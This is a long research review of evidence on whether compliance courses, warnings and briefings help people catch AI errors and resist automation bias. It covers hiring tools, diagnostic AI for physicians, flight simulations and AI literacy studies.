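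Employees who take a quiz unsupervised can now paste the questions into a chatbot. If the chatbot can answer them, every employee can pass, and the score measures the chatbot instead of the employee. Performance tests taken on a computer have the same weakness. Peh and colleagues gave a current model a source text and a draft with planted errors, and it corrected every error in all 15 runs. An employer that wants either kind of test to measure its reviewers has to control which tools they use during it.

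### Four ways to evaluate a course

Training researchers have long distinguished passing a test from doing the job better. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick proposed a four-level model for evaluating training. SIOP's *Training*, a teaching text from a society of industrial psychologists, describes it as still one of the most widely used. The examples below apply the model to a course for recruiters who review match scores.

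| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactions | What trainees thought of the course | Recruiters rate the course as useful |
| 2. Learning | What trainees know or can do afterwards | Recruiters pass a quiz on automation bias |
| 3. Behaviour | What trainees do differently at work | Recruiters open more low-scored profiles and correct more wrong scores |
| 4. Results | What changes for the organisation | The employer wrongly rejects fewer qualified applicants |

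A completion rate is below the lowest level, since it measures only how many people took the course. The retakeable quiz belongs to the second level. Decision quality, which the laws on human oversight are ultimately about, belongs to the third and fourth.

Employers have rarely measured whether training changes behaviour or results. Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues (1998), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria*, cite industry surveys from the mid-1990s in which companies evaluated over 90% of courses by trainees' reactions, about a third by learning, about a tenth by behaviour and almost none by results.

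If success at one level reliably predicted success at the next, an employer could give a quiz and infer success at the later levels. Alliger and colleagues tested this by collecting 111 correlations from 34 studies of training. They divided the learning level into knowledge straight after the course, knowledge some time later, and demonstrations of skill such as simulations and role plays. They compared each with "transfer", meaning the use of the training on the job.

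| Measure | Average correlation with behaviour on the job | Number of correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge straight after training | 0.11 | 16 |
| Knowledge some time later | 0.08 | 4 |
| Skill demonstrated in training | 0.18 | 7 |
| Trainees' opinion of how useful the course was | 0.18 | 3 |
| Trainees' enjoyment of the course | 0.07 | 6 |

A correlation of 0.11 is very weak. If both measures follow a normal curve, about 53 or 54 of every 100 people in the top half of the test scores will also be in the top half for behaviour, compared with 50 by chance. Imprecise measurement explains little of this weakness, because correcting for the average reliability of both measures raises the correlation only to about 0.14.

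The average correlation was 0.16 where both measures closely matched the content of the training, and 0.04 where one of them did not. Questions about the errors of the particular hiring tool might therefore predict more than general questions about AI. Skill demonstrations did somewhat better than knowledge tests (0.18 compared with 0.11), but with so few correlations the difference may be chance. They did no better than asking trainees whether the course would be useful.

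To explain why trainees' own opinion would do as well as a knowledge test, Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees consider the workplace they are returning to and know whether it will let them use what they learned. A recruiter who has forty seconds per candidate could score ten out of ten on a test about automation bias and still correctly predict that the course won't change their decisions.

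### Training works more often than tests predict

Training can work even when test scores correlate only weakly with behaviour. If a course improved every recruiter by the same amount, their test scores might still not predict who was best. To find out whether courses change behaviour, researchers need to compare people who took them with people who did not.

*Effectiveness of Training in Organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) combined 397 such results from research published between 1960 and 2000. The average effect was 0.63 standard deviations for learning and 0.62 for behaviour at work. An effect of 0.62 means the average trained person does better than about 73% of untrained people, which is a respectable result for a workplace programme. Only about 6% of the effects were negative.

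The two averages are almost equal but come mostly from different studies. When researchers measured both outcomes in the same people, the effect was 0.66 for learning, as measured by tests, and 0.44 for behaviour on the job, which is about a third smaller. The effect on behaviour also varied widely among programmes, and in some it was close to zero or negative.

This is the best general argument that training reviewers is worth trying, but it is entirely indirect. None of the studies involved the AI systems that reviewers check today. Arthur and colleagues also excluded programmes that train people to rate others because they considered them too different from ordinary training, although judging and rating are close to what a reviewer does. Nearly all their results came from journal articles, and journals may be less likely to publish studies of courses that failed.

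A short online course is also unlike the programmes behind the average. For thinking skills, computer-based instruction on its own had an average effect on learning of 0.40, from seven results, while equipment simulators had an effect of 0.87, from ten. The analysis contains no separate estimate of how computer-based instruction alone affected behaviour at work. Lectures had a surprisingly large effect on behaviour, 0.71 for thinking skills, so a course with a dull format can still change what people do.

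### The case for knowledge tests

Personnel psychologists have good reason to use tests of job knowledge, because scores predict how well people perform in many occupations. This is unsurprising, since some mistakes come from a lack of knowledge. The correlations with job performance are probably lower for course quizzes in part because everyone who takes the quiz has just seen the same slides. A test for job applicants covers years of learning, and applicants differ much more in what they know.

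Knowledge tests are also better than asking people how competent they feel. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, combined three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their scores on objective tests. The average correlation was 0.055, and the data were compatible with no relationship. All three studies came from one research programme. The review also describes GLAT, a 20-question multiple-choice test of knowledge about generative AI. In a study of 83 people, GLAT scores predicted performance on tasks done with AI better than self-rated proficiency did.

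General AI knowledge may be the wrong thing to test. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) studied a robotics course for US Navy personnel that included lessons on using AI. Trainees improved on applied tasks, but their scores on a general AI literacy test did not rise and did not broadly predict their performance in a competition at the end of the course. One question in the original version of the test, for example, asked which of four research fields is also a subfield of AI.

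A different set of multiple-choice questions, which described situations at work, correlated strongly with some of the competition's other tasks. In one question, the Navy compares a model's predictions of landing gear failures with engineers' reports. Many reports say only "mechanical issue", and the trainee has to work out how this affects the model. Bogart and colleagues had 13 trainees in the second group, too few to establish that scenario questions are better in general. But such questions are no harder to mark than a quiz about definitions, and an employer could easily write a few about its own hiring tool.

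Another defence of knowledge tests is that taking one helps people learn. People remember a fact longer after recalling it than after rereading it, which psychologists call the testing effect. On this view, retakes are a strength because they give weaker employees more practice.

Letting employees retake the test until they pass reduces some of these benefits more than others. Prediction depends on differences between people's scores, which are lost if the employer records only that everyone passed. The test can still improve memory somewhat if employees try to recall the answers. Someone who copies them from an answer key gets little practice, and someone who clicks through three attempts in five minutes gets it all at once, when recall is easiest. Open-book tests may still help memory. Peh and colleagues cite experiments in which students scored higher on open-book tests than on closed-book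 tests at first, but no differently on a later test. Basic exposure is reduced least, since almost everyone who passes has at some point seen that they are allowed to override the AI system's score.

Employers could easily recover much of the lost information by keeping first-attempt scores and drawing new questions for each retake. The Texas form already has a line for the original score. To test whether the quiz measures something the job needs, an employer could also plant errors in its reviewers' work and check whether people with higher first scores catch more of them and override fewer correct outputs.

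A performance test measures both rates directly, on the task itself, and some airports already test their baggage screeners this way. Tests with few cases cause problems, though. A reviewer who catches all five planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of planted errors, giving 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Peh and colleagues also stress that people's performance varies greatly from task to task, so a dependable score requires many cases. For example, someone who is good at spotting misread job titles may be poor at spotting a biased ranking.

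### What a reviewer needs besides knowledge

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers are effective only if they have the power to change the outcome (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), control over their own actions (self-control), and intentions that fit the role. Each of these is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the risk.

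A quiz comes closest to measuring epistemic access. It can show whether a recruiter knows what a match score means, how the model tends to fail and where the override button is. But epistemic access means knowing enough about the decision at hand, including whether something is going wrong with it. The participants in the heart-sound experiment knew how to classify the recordings, but most did not realise that the AI had stopped working.

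A knowledge test largely cannot measure causal power, meaning an employee's actual influence on the outcome. Employees can correctly answer that they may override the system even if their manager reverses every override. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options", because the person only seems to have an influence. To find out whether employees have causal power, an employer would have to check what happened after past overrides.

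Self-control includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. A ten-minute quiz measures people when they are alert and know they are being tested, so it can't detect a lapse in the third hour of a shift. An error deliberately planted in the work at that point could reveal one.

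Intentions are the hardest of the four to test with questions, because the desired answer is usually obvious. A recruiter who dislikes a certain group of applicants can still choose the option that condemns discrimination. Ordinary conflicts of interest are probably more common than such dislike. In an example from Sterz and colleagues, an HR manager has to invite only the best candidates but also guard against unfairness, which may mean inviting people the system ranks lower. They also warn that requiring a report after each override, which is meant to make people accountable, can discourage them from overriding at all.

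Sterz and colleagues are optimistic about training and say it can support all four conditions. Good training can teach people to notice when their attention slips, or how to intervene quickly. But they are describing what training could do in principle, and a quiz at the end would detect only a small part of any such benefit. It would also miss a complete failure on the three conditions it doesn't test.

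Auditors face the same difficulty when they check an employer's oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer has received adequate training, with studies that observe whether overseers detect faulty outputs and correctly override them. Such studies are expensive, and their results may not apply to another workplace or to the next version of the software. The paper suggests starting with the checklist and running an empirical test if the result is unclear. A quiz that staff can retake would rarely lead to such a test, because almost every employer can show that its staff have passed.

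## Experiments on warnings and short briefings

The simplest thing a compliance course can do is tell reviewers that the AI system makes mistakes, which is the correct answer to one question on the Texas quiz. Several research groups have tested such warnings by giving them to some people but not others and counting how many of a system's errors each group followed. These experiments test warnings directly, but they are only indirect evidence on compliance courses because none of the participants took one.

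### An invented disease and an AI with a blind spot

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments in which people imagined they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark pink and light yellow cells. A majority of dark cells meant that the patient had the disease for some participants, and that the patient did not have it for others. The majority colour made up 60%, 70% or 80% of the cells, so people could find the right answer by looking carefully. The researchers excluded anyone who failed a short practice test twice.

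Participants then classified 60 samples, each labelled "positive" or "negative" by a simulated AI. The AI labelled 50 correctly and got the other ten wrong, which were all the samples with one particular mix of colours. The researchers kept those samples out of the first ten so that participants would not distrust the AI from the start. Afterwards, participants classified 25 more samples without the AI, which showed whether they had picked up its bias.

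In one experiment with 175 university students, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest received no figure. A second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. All participants, warned or not, also read that such systems can help to reduce human error. Vicente and Matute then repeated the second experiment with 243 new people and added a group who read the warning but worked without the AI.

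The task had only two possible answers, so every mistake on a mislabelled sample was a commission error and every mistake on a correctly labelled one was a false override. The averages below are calculated from the error rates Vicente and Matute published for each mix of colours. For the group without the AI, they are the rates of wrong answers on the same samples.

| Experiment | Group | People | Wrong labels followed, of 10 | Right labels overridden, of 50 | Later errors on the same mix of colours, without AI |
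|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | "20% wrong" | 64 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 7% |
| Percentages | "80% correct" | 52 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 13% |
| Percentages | No figure | 59 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 19% |
| General warning | Warned | 100 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 14% |
| General warning | Not warned | 98 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 28% |
| Repeat | Warned | 81 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 15% |
| Repeat | Not warned | 84 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Repeat | Warned, no AI | 78 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 6% |

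Students who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong caught 87% of the errors, compared with 71% for students given no figure. The difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted task, when students without a figure began to follow the AI more often. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing errors works better than stressing accuracy, but their data support this only weakly, since the two groups given a percentage did not differ significantly. They also cite earlier experiments in which giving people a performance figure, however it was phrased, made them less willing to accept an AI's advice.

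In the heart-sound trial, the researchers suspected that a stated accuracy of 96% had led participants to doubt themselves. There is no sign of that harm here, since the students who read "80% correct" did no worse than those who read no figure, although 80% gives people much less reason to doubt themselves than 96%.

At the end, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. Those who had received no figure gave the most accurate average estimate, 22%, against a true rate of 17%. They could have answered a quiz question about the AI's reliability fairly well, but they had already accepted almost three of its ten wrong labels, more than any other group.

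### The same warning, tested twice

In the first experiment, the general warning cut the number of wrong labels that people followed from 3.0 to 1.7 out of ten, and the warned group also made fewer errors of the same kind after the AI was removed. In the repeat, the warned group followed 3.2 wrong labels and the unwarned group 3.5, which is not a significant difference.

The two experiments, pooled with more weight on the more precise one, suggest that the warning prevents a little under 10% of errors. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%, so the effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to fairly useful.

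People who worked without the AI did far better on the ten samples it mislabelled, getting an average of 0.4 wrong. They did slightly worse on the other 50, where the AI would have helped them, but averaged only 1.9 mistakes over all 60 samples, compared with 3.8 for the warned group and 3.9 for the unwarned group. Both of those groups beat the AI, which made ten mistakes, but the warned group would have made about half as many mistakes without it.

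Vicente and Matute are more optimistic about the warning's effect after the AI was removed. In the repeat, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. They take this as evidence that the warning stops people from absorbing the AI's bias. But the difference between the warned group (15%) and the unwarned group (24%) was not significant. It is about two standard errors in a simple comparison, and in the same direction as in the earlier experiment. The warning therefore probably gives some lasting protection, though the repeat alone does not establish it.

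The task also made it easier for a warning to help, because a suspicious participant could find the right answer by looking at the picture again. This is probably why the warned groups overrode hardly any more correct labels than the unwarned groups. The last 25 samples included five with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where looking again could not help. On those five, the warning made no detectable difference to how often participants leaned towards the AI's earlier bias. Recruiters' cases are often more like these ambiguous samples, because two competent people can disagree about whether an applicant's experience fits the job.

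### More checking in a hiring task

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested instructions in a task much closer to the recruiter's. Their 93 participants, nine in ten of them full-time students, acted as human resources professionals. For each of two vacancies, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability.

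The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find the errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

All participants read instructions for using the dashboard, and 28 read nothing else. Another 33 also read how the AI had calculated the ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. The remaining 32 read that European data protection law required them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would later answer questions about their reasoning.

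| Average result | Basic instructions | Warning about errors | Reminder of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first vacancy | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Self-rated decision quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first vacancy, of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second vacancy, of 5 | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

Participants who read the warning opened almost twice as many detailed pages for the first vacancy as the group with basic instructions. For the second, they spent twice as long on transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, but still only 32 seconds. Most other measures of checking did not differ significantly.

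The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly, but they did not choose significantly better applicants for either vacancy. For the second vacancy, the group with basic instructions did slightly better. An employer that evaluated the warning by these self-ratings would have concluded that it worked.

The self-rating was also a poor measure of decision quality. Two of its four questions were about whether participants had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking. People who had just read that checking was essential, and had done more of it, would score higher on those questions even if they chose the wrong applicants.

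This does not rule out a benefit. The group with basic instructions already chose more than four of the five suitable applicants, which left little room for improvement, and a small effect can easily go undetected in groups of about 30 people. Participants who opened more detailed pages tended to choose better, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.34 for the two vacancies. Checking may have helped them, or the more capable participants may have checked more.

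Kupfer and colleagues also varied the overview screen. Half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. Those with the single score spent less time on the overview (106 seconds versus 181 for the first vacancy). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they checked beyond the overview or in how well they chose.

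### Reminders of responsibility

Compliance slides often cite a law and tell employees that they are responsible for the outcome. Kupfer and colleagues' reminder did the same, and participants who read it reported feeling more responsible than the others. But they did not check significantly more than the group with basic instructions, nor did they rate their decisions significantly higher or choose better applicants.

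Kupfer and colleagues had expected the reminder to help, because an earlier flight-simulation study found less automation bias among people who were held responsible for their overall performance or accuracy. They offer two explanations for why their result differed. First, people in an experiment may already feel evaluated, so a reminder adds little. Second, other research suggests that people perform better when held responsible for how they decide, but not when held responsible for the outcome.

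Professional pilots responded similarly. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of the condition they were assigned to, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This correlation doesn't show that an employer could produce the same feeling with a training slide, since careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable.

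### Can instructions prevent automation bias?

The strongest published claim against briefings is Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. They drew on flight-simulation experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues, but in one of those experiments a briefing reduced errors.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes that experiment. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a set of gauges and a map. An automated aid alerted them when a gauge or the map required a response. It failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong directives, each a chance for a commission error.

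All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right, so they had all received a warning at least as clear as Vicente and Matute's. The rest of the briefing varied. Some students were told that they could check the aid against the gauges, and others that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about people's tendency to rely too much on automation, the two kinds of error this causes, and how to avoid them.

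| Briefing | Wrong directives followed, of 6 | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students can check | 3.84 | 36% |
| Students must check | 3.31 | 45% |
| Students must check, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 | 57% |

The explanation cut commission errors by about a third compared with the basic briefing. According to Skitka, the order to check had no effect of its own. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive, but neither this prompt nor having a partner made a difference.

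None of the briefings reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal article on the experiment, also reports that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

One plausible reason is that a wrong directive reminds people of the briefing, while an unannounced event does not. Another experiment in the NASA report supports this. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of six unannounced events, while students who had never had an aid missed only 0.18. The aid had made them stop watching, and a briefing beforehand does little to prevent that. In hiring, a similar briefing might prompt a recruiter to question a surprisingly low score but not to look for a missing licence when the software has raised no warning.

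Parasuraman and Manzey are right if "prevent" means eliminate, since even the best-briefed students followed more than two of the six wrong directives. They are also right about omission errors in this experiment. But the fullest briefing raised the catch rate from 36% to 57%, which contradicts the common reading of their verdict, that instructions make no difference. The participants were students, and the briefing may not help experts as much. Skitka mentions a parallel simulation in which automation bias persisted among professional pilots. The verdict also leaves open whether practice with a system's failures helps more than a briefing.

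The content of the briefing seems to matter. Kupfer and colleagues tested two longer sets of instructions, both of which told participants to verify the ratings. Only the set that explained how the AI worked and could fail led to significantly more checking than the basic instructions. In Skitka's experiment, too, telling participants to check had little effect without an explanation. Both studies were fairly small, and neither perfectly isolated the effect of the explanation. Still, a course designer with room for one slide should probably use it to describe how the system fails rather than repeat that reviewers must check.

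### When rejecting the AI takes extra work

Even a warned reviewer has to make an effort to override the system. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of requiring slightly more effort. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions tables. The participants received no warning or oversight course, so the experiment is direct evidence about reviewing but not about training.

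After a short tutorial, each participant checked ten figures. The researchers scored the last seven, four of which were wrong. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. The others only had to mark the AI's figure as incorrect.

People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but made fewer false overrides, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the threshold for overriding without making people worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. The abstract of the published version of *Bias in the Loop* mentions the missed errors but not the reduction in false overrides,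 so someone who read only the abstract would think the extra work only did harm.

The result fits Sterz and colleagues' concern about requiring a report after every override. In hiring, such a rule might cancel the effect of a warning.

Beck and colleagues also made the first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. This made no meaningful difference to how people judged the remaining seven. Some participants may not have noticed the early errors, but the result suggests that just encountering mistakes does not make people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants did not help either.

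Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey at least a week earlier, those who were more sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, but they also made more false overrides. Sceptical people may differ in other ways, so a course that made people more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

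Detection depended much more on the type of error than on any of the experimental conditions. Participants caught 82% of figures with a spelling mistake or an invented value, and about 77% of figures that the AI had taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the definitions they had been given, for example on whether a figure covered the whole company. Those definitions were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but reading them was not enough for most people to apply them. A general warning would hardly have helped, since participants had to understand a definition to see that a figure broke it.

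### From a few minutes to a year

In the experiments on warnings and briefings, people read or heard the message shortly before the task. Vicente and Matute's online participants finished the whole study in about 14 minutes. A Texas employee who takes an annual course may have to remember the same message for months, and none of these researchers retested participants even a day later. The effect may weaken much sooner than that. In the repeat of the general-warning experiment, warned participants followed more wrong labels in the second half of the AI-assisted task than in the first. Kupfer and colleagues recommend regularly reminding reviewers of possible errors. An employer could put these reminders on the review screen instead of in a course.

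The participants were mostly students or people recruited online, and their decisions didn't affect real applicants or patients. Kupfer and colleagues argue that students can reasonably stand in for new human resources staff, who may be the most likely to receive such software. They also expect experienced recruiters to rely on it less. But experienced recruiters work under more pressure than a student given ten applicants and ten minutes, and their software may make fewer errors. Vicente and Matute's AI was wrong one time in six, so participants soon saw the warning confirmed. A recruiter whose software is wrong one time in a hundred could work for days without seeing an error that confirms the warning.

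A warning can also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a model that was in fact fair. Kupfer and colleagues' count of suitable applicants reflects both missed errors and false overrides, but Skitka compared the briefings only on omission and commission errors, so we don't know how many correct directives the best-briefed students ignored. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations. If reviewers catch 57% of the errors instead of 36%, they correct about ten more. But if the share of correct recommendations they wrongly override also rises by 1.1 percentage points, they add about ten mistakes and cancel the gain.

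## Studies of longer courses and AI literacy

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan ran a trial in which they planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to physicians. Before the trial, the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. The course was about a hundred times as long as the 11-minute one sold to Texas employers.

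### Wrong advice after 20 hours of training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half of them, chosen at random, saw the unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six. Three physicians who did not know who had received which advice scored the answers. The trial has since appeared in the journal *NEJM AI*, and the preprint gives these results:

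| Average result | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Accuracy of the preferred diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in each case where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on physicians who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

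Every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that wrong advice still did harm after training, but it can't show whether the training reduced that harm. Untrained physicians might have lost 25 points to the same errors, in which case the course would have prevented almost half the loss, or they might have lost the same 14 points as the trained physicians.

The trial also had no group working without AI, so it is hard to know how much of the 14-point gap is automation bias. The comparison group received good advice on all six cases, which presumably raised its scores. A physician who ignored ChatGPT would have missed that help and could have scored lower without being biased. The preprint attributes the whole gap to automation bias, which probably explains only part of it.

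Under the scoring plan in the trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earn a point for each plausible diagnosis among their top three, up to two points for their preferred diagnosis, and more for the evidence and next steps they list. The score also doesn't measure how often physicians catch planted errors, because a physician could accept one and still earn points elsewhere.

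A later trial by the same group suggests that trained physicians still had room to improve. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice again contained errors in three of the six cases. A randomly chosen subset also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three other language models. This subset scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light gave them information about each case rather than a new skill, and an employer could also show it to untrained reviewers.

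### What trained physicians gain from AI

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also by Qazi's group, tested whether access to a language model helps physicians who have learned to use one. The researchers randomly gave some of 60 AI-trained physicians a language model in addition to their conventional resources. Among the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

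Qazi's group randomised access to the model, not the training. The trial is therefore good evidence that trained physicians benefit from AI, but it did not test whether untrained physicians would benefit less. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a study of Spanish physicians, nevertheless cites the trial in support of the view that physicians "may benefit more from LLM support when they receive AI-literacy training".

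Training may not explain why physicians without such a course gained less from a language model in an earlier trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to a model raised their scores by only 2 points (−4 to 8). But the physicians who worked without the model in that trial already had a median score of 74%, so they had much less room to improve than physicians averaging 42.6%. The trials also recruited different people at different times.

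In the Pakistani trial, the language model alone scored 11.5 points (5.5 to 17.5) higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. Some physicians may not have asked it about every case, or may have left out details when they did. Others may have rejected correct suggestions, which would be false overrides. Trained physicians therefore seem to lose points both by accepting wrong advice and by failing to use correct advice.

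### Literacy scores and behaviour

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, did randomise the training, but it was short. They assigned 274 people in the United States to either an 11-minute video on the history of AI or a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which participants play a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate sample answers and pick the response that would earn a higher reward. Some examples deal with stereotypes, manipulation and emotional appeals.

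Participants then rated their own AI literacy on ten items, each from 1 to 7. The tutorial group averaged 55.2 out of 70 and the video group 51.4, a difference of just over half a standard deviation. Next, each participant talked to a persuasive chatbot, which asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money for no particular cause, or steered people towards certain hotels, depending on the scenario.

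The tutorial reduced the odds that people complied with the chatbot by 42% (95% confidence interval 1% to 66%). If half the video group complied, this would mean that about 37% of the tutorial group did. The tutorial probably changed behaviour, but the higher literacy ratings did not explain how. Participants who rated their literacy higher were not detectably less likely to comply, and neither were those who trusted AI less.

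The tutorial group also resisted the legitimate charity more, at least in the raw figures. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to all persuasion, whether honest or manipulative. In signal detection terms, that would be a change in threshold rather than sensitivity. They see some signs of discernment. Among people who agreed to pay, the tutorial group gave more than the video group to the charity ($71.81 versus $62.54) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 versus $60.82). But these averages exclude everyone who refused, and participants knew they would not pay real money.

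This is indirect evidence for reviewers, because agreeing to donate is not an error and nobody had to check an AI output for correctness. Fan and colleagues also tested people immediately after the tutorial. Studies of students are closer to the reviewer's task, but their results are mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A 2025 preprint that Aru co-wrote found that a short course did not reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

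*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 32 US intelligence analysts could tell photographs from AI-generated images, measuring both missed fakes and false alarms. The analysts judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute slide presentation by an expert, and judged 40 more. The expert used 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones to explain typical flaws, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows, and warned against relying on any single clue. One group saw image set A before the training and set B afterwards, and the other saw them in the opposite order.

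The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because analysts recognised more of the real photographs as real. That figure is one group's change minus the other's. But both groups took the training, so the subtraction cancels the training's effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the two image sets. Averaging the two groups' changes cancels the difference in difficulty instead, and the paper's regression results then give a gain of about 5.5 points (8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones).

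Even so, half an hour of slides about specific, visible flaws seems to have made the analysts better at telling the images apart. In a separate analysis that does average over the two orders, their d′ rose by 0.36, while their threshold for calling an image AI-generated did not change significantly. Some of this gain may come from practice, because no group judged both sets without the training in between. For comparison, the invented course that turned reviewer A into reviewer C raised d′ by 0.59. The analysts took the second test immediately after the training, so the result doesn't show whether the gain lasts. Spotting a synthetic image also differs from judging whether an AI recommendation is right.

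### Comparing people who already know more about AI

Another approach is to compare people who already differ in what they know. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and how to work with it. Each participant classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer.

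In the easier rounds, participants could see everything they needed to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer recommended by the AI in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are out of all the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjustment for several differences between the samples.

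The gap is large, but it can't be attributed to training, because people weren't randomly assigned to West Point. The academy selects its cadets, and they choose a military career. The cadets were 72% male, while the public sample, drawn from nine countries, was 43% male. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. People who are sure of an answer also have less reason to change it when an AI disagrees, and the cadets were much better at the task. They classified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing.

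Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, trust in AI, and an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience. Adjustment can remove only measured differences, and even those imperfectly. This one did not cover motivation, for example, or whatever the academy looks for in applicants. The index of AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that AI education explains the gap. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. If it did, the cause could as easily be years of military instruction as anything a company could teach in a course.

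The cadets appear no better than the public at accepting correct advice, but the figures are hard to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report "algorithm aversion" rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. The totals behind these rates are about equal to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as having rejected the AI's advice.

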